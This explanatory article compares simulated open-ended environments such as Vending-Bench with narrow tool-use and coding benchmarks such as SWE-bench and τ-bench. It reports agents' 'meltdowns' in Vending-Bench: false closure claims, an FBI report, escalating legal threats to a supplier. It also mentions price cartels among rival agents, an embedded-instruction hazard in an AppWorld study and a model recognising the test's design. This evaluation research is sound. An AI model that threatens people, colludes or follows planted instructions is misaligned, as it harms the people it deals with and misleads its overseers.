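# Simulated Open-Ended Environments and Narrow Skill Tests for Evaluating AI Agents

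## What the two kinds of test are

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools. It reads a request, calls a search function or runs some code, reads the result, and continues until it stops or runs out of time. It makes sense to test an agent before giving it real work, and two kinds of test have developed. A simulated open-ended environment is an artificial business, workplace or town in which the agent spends a long time on a broad goal that it can pursue in many ways. A narrow skill test is a set of short, separate tasks in one skill, usually tool use or coding, each with a specified correct result.

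### One hotel booking

Suppose an agent handles a hotel guest's request to move a Friday night booking to Saturday. The language model only produces text, so a program around it, called the scaffold (many authors write "harness"), has to do everything else. The scaffold puts the guest's message and the hotel's rules into the model's prompt, detects when the model's output is a tool request, runs the tool, feeds the result back to the model and repeats the process. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the equation "agentic LLM = LLM + harness".

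A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) ran twelve models on the same tool-use tasks, each with a bare loop and with four scaffolds in real use. On tasks where the agent had to ask the user for a missing detail, the OpenHands scaffold put Claude Sonnet 5 10.3 points above its bare-loop score and Claude Opus 4.6 10.7 points below. Averaged over all models and settings, the four scaffolds scored 0.05 points below the bare loop, so there is no general scaffold bonus to subtract.

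The environment is everything the agent can look at or change: the reservation records, the tools that read and write them, and the guest, who may answer a question. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines it as a partially observable Markov decision process. The environment is always in some state s, here the full contents of the reservation system plus whatever the guest has in mind. The agent takes an action a, such as a tool call or a message. A transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′, an observation function determines what the agent sees, and a reward function assigns a number to what happened. Partial observability matters because the agent sees only the few lines that a tool returns, never the whole state, so it cannot learn that the guest would accept a smaller room unless it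 asks.

The agent chooses actions using a policy, π(a | h), which gives the probability of each next action a given the history h of everything the agent has seen and done so far. Because the policy is probabilistic, two attempts at the same task can end differently. One complete attempt is called a run.

A grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, then scores the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. Its example is a flight booking, but the same distinction applies to the hotel. An agent may end by saying it has made the reservation when the database contains none. A grader that reads only the closing message would pass that run. A better one checks that the Saturday booking exists and the Friday one does not, that no other guest's booking has changed, and that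 the reply to the guest is true. Yang and colleagues do roughly this, using a program to inspect the final records and language models to judge the parts that are hard to check with code.

### Simulated or live, narrow or open-ended

Tests of AI agents differ in two ways that are often confused. The environment can be simulated or live, so the agent might write to a copy of a hotel's reservation system or to the real one. The task can be narrow, such as changing one booking, or open-ended, such as running the hotel for a year. A test can combine either kind of environment with either kind of task, and all four combinations exist.

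τ-bench is simulated and narrow. The agent serves a customer of a shop or an airline, and a language model plays the customer (a simulated user). Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a vending-machine business that exists only in software, is simulated and open-ended. Project Vend took a very similar business into the live world. As Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues recount in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office, where it managed stock, set prices and dealt with customers over several weeks.

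People tend to forget that a test can be both live and narrow. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 153 everyday tasks, such as purchases, appointments and job applications, on 144 production websites. To avoid placing real orders, a person first identifies the one web request in each task that would commit the action. During the run, the test software captures and blocks that final request but lets all other traffic through. The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks.

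The answers to both questions are matters of degree. ClawBench runs on live websites up to the final click. Zhang and colleagues place older web tests on a scale from recorded pages, where the agent only predicts the next action, to working copies of sites on the tester's own machines, to the real web. "Narrow" describes the specified result, which can still take many steps to reach. The reference solutions in MultiVerse take a median of 17 tool calls across at least two services. TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm with set tasks, falls somewhere between narrow and open-ended. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) groups it with environments that have interconnected records, company policies and actions that change the state of the firm.

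### What "real-world" usually means

Titles are a poor guide to which combination a test uses. The full title of MultiVerse includes "Real-World Task Delegation", yet all 35 of its services, including Gmail, Slack and Stripe, are simulations that engineers wrote from the originals' documentation, and no email leaves the machine. The simulations do preserve the interface. MultiVerse has 809 tools, and the one for updating a slide presentation takes 84 input fields, some nested seven levels deep. This complexity is a real source of difficulty that simpler mock-ups miss.

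Simulation is the normal case. Yang and colleagues sorted 33 other benchmarks by the tools they supply. Nine are coding, web or computer-use tests with general actions such as clicks and terminal commands, and four supply no tools at all. Of the other 20, 15 run on simulated services and five on live ones. Some benchmarks also have a language model generate the environment during the test. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) takes 281 tools from a production catalogue and has a model write what each tool returns.

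Simulation avoids several problems with live systems. Live business tools impose rate limits, often have no isolated copy to practise on, and hold real customer data that a mistake could alter. Live websites also change over time. *WebForge* (2026) cites a check of one older web benchmark in which 12% of the sampled tasks had expired within a year.

A simulated environment leaves out parts of the real one. *WebForge* argues that controlled sites make agents look more robust than they are because they have no pop-ups, cookie dialogs or network delays. When a model simulates the environment, it can also get things wrong. In one task from *OccuBench* (2026), a set of professional tasks simulated this way, the agent had to assign a database specialist from a staff roster. GPT-5.2, which was simulating the environment, returned a roster without the specialist. The agent picked the only person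 listed and failed, although its strategy was correct.

A test with a simulated user also requires choices about how that user behaves. The simulated user in MultiVerse has a short list of facts that the agent needs, and it is designed to reveal them mainly when asked directly. In the setting built around such missing facts, the agent never consulted the user in 29.5% of attempts. That figure would presumably have been different for the same agents if the simulated user had volunteered more.

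### Two senses of "open-world"

The phrase "open-world" makes the confusion worse, because two groups of researchers use it for nearly opposite things.

In the older sense, taken from games, an open world is a large artificial environment. Li and colleagues use the category "open world games" for those in which an agent explores a large space with little feedback, and their leading example runs on Minecraft. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) uses "open-world" for agents that build a library of skills through play. Van Duijn and colleagues' section "Evaluating Agents in Open World Environments" covers websites on private servers as well as games.

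In the newer sense, "open-world" refers to the actual world. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, the paper version of the essay, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) use the term for long, messy, real-world tasks that evaluators run a few times and judge mainly by reading logs of what the agent did. They classify a test by five features: whether it takes place in a live setting, how long and complex the task is, how many tasks there are, whether people may step in when the agent gets stuck on something incidental, and whether the result is judged by the logs or by a single score.

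The two usages are far enough apart to put WebArena, a set of working copies of websites, in different categories. The textbook discusses it under "open world", but the essay version of Kapoor and colleagues' work puts it on the third of five levels, as an "outcome-only" benchmark, and puts open-world evaluations on the fifth.

The newer usage is also somewhat inconsistent. Kapoor and colleagues use five features to identify open-world evaluations, and no single feature is decisive. They therefore count Claude Plays Pokémon, in which a model played a video game on a livestream, though they acknowledge that it ran in a sandbox. The five features combine the distinction between live and simulated tests with the distinction between narrow and open-ended ones. That is defensible for early warning of what agents can do at their best, but unhelpful for anyone asking how simulation affects a result.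 Two plainer terms avoid this problem: "simulated open-ended environment" for an artificial world that gives the agent many ways to act, and "real-setting evaluation" for any test in which the agent deals with real people, money, websites or institutions.

### From dungeons to simulated firms

Researchers were testing agents in game worlds before language models could play them. NetHack, a text-based dungeon game with exploration, combat and inventory management, became a standard research environment in 2020, and MineDojo built a large suite of tasks on Minecraft in 2022. Researchers still use these worlds, and *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) takes NetHack as its main long-horizon domain. It also reports a separate measure of progress alongside the game's score because a high score does not always mean that the player is closer to winning, a recurring concern with open-ended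 tests.

Narrow tests for language-model agents arrived in 2023 and 2024. SWE-bench used reported bugs from real software projects, WebArena had 812 tasks on four self-hosted web applications, and τ-bench added a simulated customer. Early scores were low. GPT-4 scored 14.41% on WebArena, compared with 78.24% for people, according to *WebForge*. Anthropic notes that models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, rose from 40% to more than 80% within a year.

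Long simulations of social and working life developed over the same period. In 2023 a research team built Smallville, a simulated town whose characters, each driven by a language model, plan their days, form memories and talk to one another. The goal was believable behaviour rather than a score. Simulations of business followed, with TheAgentCompany in December 2024 and Vending-Bench in early 2025. Claude Plays Pokémon, which returned to a game world, started in February 2025, and the model spent nearly 80 hours stuck in one level. Two live experiments, AI Village and Project Vend, began in April and June. In AI Village, several agents with their own computers pursue real-world goals such as raising money for charity.

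None of these replaced the others. In November 2026, the best pairing of model and scaffold on MultiVerse, GPT-6 Astra with OpenHands, scored 70.0%. That same month, the best agent on *EverydayBench* (2026), a live-web test of 77 tasks with success criteria fixed in advance, scored 54.55%. The two tests use different tasks, so the gap between the scores doesn't measure what simulation leaves out.

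### Validity, reliability and carry-over

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. A score with low validity can be too high or too low. If the hotel's grader checks only the new date, an agent that moves the booking but also cancels the guest's dinner reservation gets full marks. If a website shows the agent a puzzle meant to keep out bots, an agent that could easily have made the booking scores zero.

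Tests that share a name may not measure the same ability. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models through four tests of agent safety and compared the rankings. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The four tests cover three different risks, so the low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that any of them is bad, but a model's safety result on one is little help in predicting its results on the others.

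Reliability means getting the same answer twice, which depends partly on how consistent the agent is. In Anthropic's example, an agent succeeds in 75% of runs, so its chance of succeeding in all of three independent runs is 0.75³, or about 42%. This measure is usually called pass^k, where k is the number of runs, and it is the one that matters to a business such as a hotel. Another measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k runs, which is about 98% for the same agent over three runs.

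The measuring instrument can also affect the results. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that agents' success rates on τ-bench's shop tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Even a reliable test may not be valid. For example, a grader that passes every run ending in the word "done" is perfectly consistent, but it doesn't check whether the agent completed the task.

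Carry-over is the degree to which test results predict results in real use. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) give some idea of how fragile carry-over might be. They took tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps, and added up to four hazards to each task without changing its correct result. In the first hazard, an acquaintance asks for a change that only the user should authorise. In the second, a record contains an instruction to any reader. In the third, the agent reads a suggestion to make changes in an app that the task does not involve. In the fourth, a tool fails without showing whether the action went through, so an agent that retries without checking may pay twice.

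The average pass rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3% with all four hazards in place, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. Lia and Dipta conclude that a score in a clean world is an upper limit on real-world performance. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the hazardous world is also simulated and nobody has counted how often real users meet all four hazards in one task. Still, an agent's success clearly depends on conditions that most tests leave out.

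Researchers defend four ways of testing agents: simulated open-ended environments, narrow tool-use and coding tests, tests in real settings, and simulated workplaces with checkable outcomes. They disagree on whether each test measures the ability it is meant to measure, whether people can score the results cheaply and reliably, whether agents behave in a simulation as they do in reality, and whether the results hold in deployment.

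## The case for simulated open-ended environments

Anthropic argues that the economic value of models depends on whether they can work for days or weeks without human intervention, and a test that ends after twenty tool calls gives little evidence about this ability. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the start-up Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a long simulation, to measure it. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) recalls that most benchmarks the two founders knew of in 2024 asked single questions. Simulating a whole company seemed too ambitious, so they settled on a vending machine.

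### One simulated year

The current version is Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. Its prompt tells the agent that it manages a machine in San Francisco, that it will get no further help, and that only its bank balance after one year counts. The agent starts with $500. The location fee is $2 a day, so an agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days. An agent that fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row goes bankrupt, and its run ends early.

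To sell anything, the agent has to find a supplier. It searches the internet for wholesalers and emails them, but a simulation produces the replies. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes how this worked in the original version. If the agent wrote to a real wholesaler's address, the program looked up facts about that wholesaler and had GPT-4o write a realistic reply, which arrived the next day. To place an order, the agent had to state the products, the quantities, the delivery address and an account number to charge. The goods arrived a few days later.

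Deliveries go to a storage facility, and the agent uses tools to move stock from there into the machine and set prices. Card payments reach its account within a day, but cash stays in the machine until the agent collects it. In the original version, each action took between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the agent could skip to the next day. Every morning it received any new e-mail and a list of what had sold.

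A program calculates sales once a day. Backlund and Petersson describe the steps in words, and as a formula they come to roughly this:

sales = base sales × (1 + elasticity × (price − reference price) / reference price) × calendar × weather × variety + noise

GPT-4o chose each product's base sales, reference price and elasticity once, and the program kept those values. Elasticity is the percentage change in sales for each 1% change in price. The calendar factor adjusts for the day of the week and the month. The variety factor increases sales for a good range of products and can cut them by up to half if the range is too wide. Finally, the program rounds the result and caps it at the stock in the machine.

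Suppose a soda has base sales of 10 a day, a reference price of $2.00 and an elasticity of −1.5, and the agent buys it for $1.00. At $2.00 it earns $10.00 a day. At $2.40, which is 20% above the reference price, sales fall by 30% to 7 and profit is $9.80. The most profitable price, about $2.17, earns $10.21, so small changes in the retail price barely affect profit. If the supplier charges $1.40 instead, even the best retail price earns only about $7.01. With numbers like these, an agent gains far more from bargaining with suppliers than from adjusting retail prices. This fits Andon Labs' report that the top models buy at good prices and keep using their tools at a steady rate all year.

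The score is the bank balance at the end of the year. Unsold stock doesn't count, so a sensible agent runs down its stored stock in the last weeks. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

### The first results, in 2025

The original version differed in ending runs after 2,000 messages rather than after a year, and in scoring net worth, which included cash still in the machine and unsold stock at cost. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,217.93 and o3-mini with $906.86. One person, who played for five hours with no prior knowledge of the task, finished with $844.05. Four of the nine models averaged less than the $500 they started with.

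Results varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. Sonnet earned far more than the human player in its best runs, but in its worst it sold nothing and ended with $476. Backlund and Petersson expect that people would vary much less, which is plausible, but they had data from only one human run.

Most failures started when an agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of the delivery date its supplier had given, before the goods had arrived. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but many agents instead went into what the paper calls "meltdown" loops. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent decided that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime, and it answered every later prompt by insisting that the business no longer existed. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily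 legal threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. For about 1,300 messages, an o3-mini agent typed out the names of its tools instead of calling them.

A full context window, the limit on how much text a model can take in at once, does not seem to explain why sales stopped. Backlund and Petersson limited the agent's view of its history to the latest 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and compared the day this memory filled up with the day sales stopped. Across the nine models, the correlation was 0.167. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, while Haiku stopped 24 days before. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents with a larger memory did worse than agents with a smaller one.

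This is decent evidence that a growing input was not the main cause, but weaker evidence against memory problems in general. With nine data points, a correlation would have to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Seven of the nine models also stopped selling after their memory had filled up and older messages had begun to drop out of it, so some may have lost information they needed.

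### The second version and its leaderboard

Vending-Bench 2 added difficulties that Andon Labs encountered when running real vending machines. Some suppliers now quote unreasonable prices or advertise one thing and deliver another, and even honest ones try to get as much as they can. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders. The length and scoring changed too, so dollar figures from the two versions are not comparable.

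In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with an average of $15,514.70 over five runs. Later that month, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models, with six runs each. By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese media report. The table shows selected results.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported by |
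| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 新智元, November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Andon Labs, September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Andon Labs, September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Andon Labs, September 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Andon Labs, September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 新智元, November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Andon Labs, September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | Andon Labs, September 2026 |
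| Grok 4.3 | $35 | Andon Labs, September 2026 |

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, according to the research group Epoch AI. Gemini 4 Carbon earned about 26% of that. The $63,000 is the designers' estimate of what their simulation allows, not the result of a person playing it, so it is more useful for judging how much higher scores could go than for comparing models with shopkeepers.

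### Errors over thousands of turns

The main argument for long runs is that errors add up. According to Petersson's talk, Vending-Bench 2 typically takes about 2,000 turns, compared with about 10 for tests of tool use such as τ-bench, 30 for tests of computer use such as OSWorld, 75 for typical coding tasks, and 175 for the hardest coding, cybersecurity and science tasks. These figures are rough, since Petersson had Claude make the chart and had not surveyed every benchmark. Andon Labs gives a higher figure for Vending-Bench 2, 3,000 to 6,000 messages, presumably because it counts the agent's messages and the replies separately.

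If an agent gets 99.9% of its turns right, errors are independent and any single error ruins the run, it would succeed in 99% of 10-turn tasks, 84% of 175-turn tasks and 14% of 2,000-turn tasks. Its results would be hard to distinguish from a perfect agent's unless the test was long.

The 2025 runs illustrate why an evaluator cannot predict performance on a long task by measuring the error rate on short ones and multiplying. Errors were not fatal in themselves, since a late delivery does little harm if the agent checks again. They were also not independent. Once Sonnet had written that its business was closed, that statement stayed in the history it was reading, and its later messages built on it. Some agents recovered after long failures. One Gemini 2.0 Flash agent declared failure and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages, then noticed the date on an old e-mail, restocked the machine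 and made some sales. A task that ends soon after the first mistake makes it hard to measure how often an agent recovers.

The effects of business decisions also compound in a more ordinary way. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending simulation with machines at several sites, points out that shorter shopping and sales tests usually end with a completed task, dialogue or transaction, whereas a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterwards. For example, an agent that overpays for its first order has less money for the second.

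Some evidence suggests that a high score on short tasks does not guarantee good results over a simulated year. Claude Fable 5.1 passed nearly all of Lia and Dipta's hazard-free AppWorld tasks, yet its average balance on Vending-Bench 2 was about a third of GPT-6 Astra's. This shows that the two tests reward different things, though the difference in task length may not be the reason. Training in business skills may also matter. Petersson reports that Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than the older Opus 4.7, which surprised his team so much that they first suspected a fault in the benchmark. He attributes the drop to Anthropic's decision to remove a part of the training meant to develop such skills.

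Developers train their models heavily on code, and Petersson also sees the test as a way to check whether the resulting abilities carry over to running a vending business, which involves finding suppliers, haggling and judging demand.

### A world that changes unasked

In most narrow tests, the records change only when the agent or the simulated user does something. In Vending-Bench 2, a supplier can close while the agent is busy with something else, and demand changes from summer to winter whether or not the agent adjusts its orders. To do well, an agent has to keep rechecking things it once knew to be true. The delivery failures of 2025 happened because the agents treated an expected date as a fact instead of rechecking it.

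Long runs also give an agent time to discover patterns not mentioned in the prompt. In its best run, Sonnet tracked average daily sales and worked out that weekends were busier, which the human player never noticed.

Several groups have followed this reasoning and built their own simulated stores. *AutoVend* lists Merchant-Bench and StoreBench, which each simulate one online store; RetailBench, which simulates a supermarket; and E-Commerce Bench, in which an agent runs up to four online stores from a shared warehouse.

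The weakness of the argument is that the surprises come from a list the designers wrote, whereas a real market would surprise the designers too. In Vending-Bench 2, that list is also public. According to 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the paper that every product has a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales, and it correctly suspected that a supplier's collapse was part of the test.

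### Other agents that respond

Customers in Vending-Bench follow a formula, so they never change their minds about the agent, but other agents can. In Vending-Bench Arena, each agent runs its own machine at the same location as its rivals. Agents can undercut one another, trade or make deals, and some have formed price cartels. Each agent still gets its own score.

Andon Labs ran four Arena games between GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5. Compared with their year-long solo runs, Sol's average fell by 27% to $10,530, Grok's by 25% to $7,930 and Opus's by 12% to $8,094. Grok averaged $1,302 more than Opus when each ran alone, but slightly less in competition. Four games are too few to say that Opus copes better with rivals, but they do show that the same machine and customers are worth less when competitors are present, an effect that a solo test leaves out.

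*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests cooperation between agents in a world built on Kaetram, an open-source online role-playing game with a two-dimensional map, more than 380 kinds of item, and skills such as mining, cooking and smithing. The benchmark has 100 tasks written by people and 100 model-generated variations. Each task needs 3 to 20 agents and allows 25 to 55 rounds. In one task, ten agents have to produce heavy swords and an axe. Miners dig up ore and coal, a smelter turns them into iron bars, and smiths forge the weapons. Every agent starts in its own place with its own skills and equipment.

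In each round, the agents take turns reading a description of their surroundings and making one tool call, such as "harvest", "transfer" or "chat". An agent can't see the others' observations or plans, so the team has to coordinate by chat. Each tool call covers a whole sequence of game moves. Attacking a monster, for instance, includes walking to it and collecting what it drops. Shu and colleagues designed the tools this way so that the score would depend on teamwork rather than on skill with game controls. At the end, a program checks the state of the game.

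Four models played the 100 main tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did best, completing 52% of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed with 45%, ahead of GPT-5 Mini with 36%, and DeepSeek R1-70B came last with 20%. These are small or older models, so the results do not show what the strongest models could do now. GPT-5 Mini sent 44.1 messages per task, four times as many as Gemini, but completed fewer tasks. Shu and colleagues sorted the communication errors in Gemini's games and found that the largest share, 37.7%, were outdated or redundant messages, such as a question about a job that a teammate had already finished.

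AgentWorld also measures how well the team worked together, using a score called Causal Collaboration Effectiveness. The calculation starts from the actions that completed the task and works backwards. At each round, a language model judges which earlier actions made the later ones possible. The score is the number of contributing actions divided by all actions. In one three-agent crafting task, 12 of 27 actions contributed, for a score of 44.4%. A person who checked 84 of these judgments agreed with the model on 69. This is a sensible use of a language model as a grader, because "did fishing for shrimp make the later transfer of shrimp possible?" is easier to answer consistently than "how good was the teamwork?"

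Gemini's average of 0.320 mostly reflects its success rate, because a failed task counts as zero however useful the agents' actions were. Gemini's teams completed 52% of tasks and averaged 0.609 on those, and 52% of 0.609 is 0.317, nearly all of the overall average. Shu and colleagues' conclusion that less than a third of all agent actions contributed to success should therefore be read with care. The averages for successful tasks are more informative, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest, at 0.653.

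The comparison runs are more useful evidence that the tasks require a team. One Gemini agent with all the roles and items completed 28.6% of tasks, and a team that couldn't chat completed 22.9%. A team in which one agent could read every message and direct the others completed 60.0%. These percentages can't come from a single pass through 100 tasks, but they fit a subset of 35 that Shu and colleagues used for other experiments, on which the ordinary team scored 54.3%. If the runs used that subset, the team with a coordinator completed two more tasks than the ordinary team, and the team without chat completed eleven fewer.

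### A score without an early ceiling

A percentage score stops being useful as models approach 100%. Scores on SWE-bench Verified have risen so quickly that there is little room left to separate the best models. A test scored by bank balance, such as Backlund and Petersson's, has no upper limit. They concede that this makes it hard to say when such a test is finished, and suggest that it is finished once models consistently exploit the rules of the simulation and vary little between runs.

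The balance has separated models so far, and the test is in no immediate danger of running out of room for higher scores. The balance rose from $35 with Grok 4.3 to $10,537 with Grok 4.7. A straight line that Andon Labs fitted to the best Western models at each date rises by $822 a month. At that pace, the leading balance would take almost five more years to reach $63,000. Progress may not stay linear, though, and one new purchasing strategy could use up much of the remaining room at once.

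In a related argument about training, Van Duijn and colleagues say that a model can learn no more complexity than its data or environment contains, so a world that keeps producing new situations lets an agent go on learning after it has exhausted a fixed set of tasks. The same would apply to a test. This is a stronger case for worlds like AgentWorld, with many places and roles, than for a single vending machine, where the agent faces much the same decisions in month ten as in month two.

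### Running the same year again

A simulation can put every model through the same year, which is impossible with a real business. Petersson calls this limitation the "N=1 problem" and gives the example of a real café that Andon Labs transferred from one model to another. Only the first model had the publicity of the opening, so we can't tell from the takings which was the better manager.

Every agent starts with the same money, fees and rules, but events differ between runs because demand includes random noise and a language model writes the suppliers' replies to the agent's messages. Each model therefore needs several runs. At September's prices, one simulated year cost $104 in model fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, which is expensive for a benchmark but much less than a year of real trading would cost.

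Repeatability also makes possible controlled experiments that nobody could run cleanly with a real company. Backlund and Petersson changed one setting at a time and ran GPT-4o mini again. It sold far fewer items when it started with $100 instead of $500. Surprisingly, removing the daily fee did not raise sales. Without a regular cost, the agent tended to wait for the next day over and over. Shu and colleagues switched off chat in the same way, and success rates fell.

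Mistakes in a simulation are also harmless. Haiku's supplier did not exist, and Sonnet's report of a $2 theft never reached an investigator. This matters most for the weakest agents and the strangest behaviour, which an evaluator would want to see before anyone gives a model real money.

Petersson has tried to recreate real situations in simulations, where they can be repeated. An AI-run radio station had played "Erika", a marching song of the Nazi-era German army, because a listener asked for it. Andon Labs simulated this situation and made the same request 25 times to each of four models. The repetition showed how often each model would play the song, which the single real incident could not. Grok 4.3 played it more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused.

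### What a simulated dollar is worth

The standard objection is that a game score has no real-world unit. The $15,515 that GPT-6 Astra earned is simulated money, and an employer has little use for knowing that a team of agents completed 52% of the tasks in a role-playing game. Van Duijn and colleagues object more broadly that developers create and test agents mainly in simplified synthetic environments, which leaves a disconnect from real situations.

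Defenders can reply that the score isn't meant to forecast earnings. Epoch AI describes the target of Vending-Bench 2 as reliability over long stretches of work, and the balance is a convenient summary of that. Comparing models only requires running them all under the same rules. Some outcomes are also informative without being converted into real earnings. An agent that goes bankrupt because it misread a delivery date has shown a fault that would matter in any business. Narrow tests have a similar problem, since completing 70% of a benchmark's tasks doesn't mean an agent can do 70% of a job.

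This reply is convincing for finding faults and reasonably convincing for ranking models, but less convincing for measuring the gaps between them. GPT-6 Sol earned 56% more than Claude Opus 5.5, but how much better that makes it at running anything depends on the elasticities that a language model picked and on how hard the simulated suppliers bargain. A final balance also doesn't show why one model earned more than another. *AutoVend* makes this point about final outcomes in general, and describes benchmarks that score different parts of the business separately or trace profits and losses back to particular actions. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents instead start businesses in the real world, using real money.

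Andon Labs has a commercial interest in how people read these numbers, because it also sells a platform for AI-run companies and rising balances are good publicity for it. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, a profile by the start-up investor, describes the company's business as building autonomous organisations "without humans in the loop". But the company has also published plenty of unflattering results, including bankruptcies, meltdowns and its café's losses, and anyone can read the prompt that the agents receive. Outside checks would help more than weighing the company's interests against its openness. Epoch AI's page doesn't provide such a check, because it takes its scores from Andon Labs' leaderboard.

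## The case for narrow tool-use and coding tests

Narrow skill tests report the share of tasks an agent completes correctly, which is easier to interpret than a score in simulated dollars. The best-known tests are public, so outsiders can check a developer's figures. Many later tests follow the design of SWE-bench for coding or τ-bench for tool use.

### A bug report and its hidden tests

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users report bugs as "issues", and programmers propose changes as "pull requests". The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the fixes that made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks.

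Suppose a user reports that a calendar program crashes on 29 February. The model gets the report and the whole project as it stood before the fix (438,000 lines of code on average), but not the real fix or the tests that came with it. It has to write a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. A program then applies the patch and runs the tests. Some tests, such as one that creates an event on 29 February, failed on the old code and should now pass. Others, a median of 51 per task, check that what used to work still does. The patch has to pass all the tests, but it need not resemble the real fix.

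Much of the difficulty is in finding the code to change, since the real fixes change an average of only 33 lines. In 2023, Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the issues when a search program chose which files it saw, and 4.8% when it saw exactly the files the real fix changed.

Some of the tests in SWE-bench turned out to be too specific and some of the reports too vague. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) recounts that OpenAI therefore worked with the SWE-bench team on a more reliable version, SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI declared that this version had lost its value too.

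### A customer, a rulebook and a database

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. The agent has a written policy and tools that read or change the company's database. The simulated customer follows instructions that the agent can't see.

In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Under her instructions, if Davis has to choose, she wants the option that saves the most money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent has to look up the order and the prices, notice the rule and work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. It should then tell her both figures and return the bottle.

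When the conversation ends, a program scores it with a simple product:

reward = (1 if the final database matches the correct one, otherwise 0) × (1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, otherwise 0)

The agent can look things up in any order and phrase its messages as it likes. But if it also exchanges the chair, the database no longer matches and the run fails. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a run can pass without being fully correct. For example, an agent could return the bottle without Davis's confirmation, which breaks the policy but leaves the database in the same state.

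### 507 tasks, 20 runs each

In August 2026, Microsoft released ThinkingBox-Bench, a test of the same kind. Its 507 tasks are set at five fictional organisations: an online shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, and the internal help desks of a bank and a consulting firm.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a task in which a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. The simulated guest gives the booking reference and the exact preference (away from elevators and ice machines) only when the agent asks. The agent has to add the request to the booking and mark the support ticket as solved. A program compares a fingerprint of the final database with the correct one's, so a single wrong or extra change means failure. A language model also checks that the agent told the guest the room was subject to availability. Only 30 tasks check the agent's final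 message this way. In the other 477, an agent that makes the right changes passes even if it describes them wrongly to the customer.

Checking the records matters because most failed runs look successful from the outside. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent used at least one tool that changes records and ended the conversation normally.

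Microsoft's first results covered 12 models, with 20 runs of every task. GPT-5.4 did best, succeeding in 65.36% of single runs and passing 25.25% of the tasks in all 20 runs. By November, Li, Ko and colleagues had extended the results to 18 models, and Claude Opus 5 had taken the lead. The table shows six of the 18 models.

| Model | Success rate in a single run | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks passed at least once in 20 runs |
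| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 241 (47.5%) | 401 (79.1%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 128 (25.2%) | 462 (91.1%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 82 (16.2%) | 440 (86.8%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 231 (45.6%) | 360 (71.0%) |
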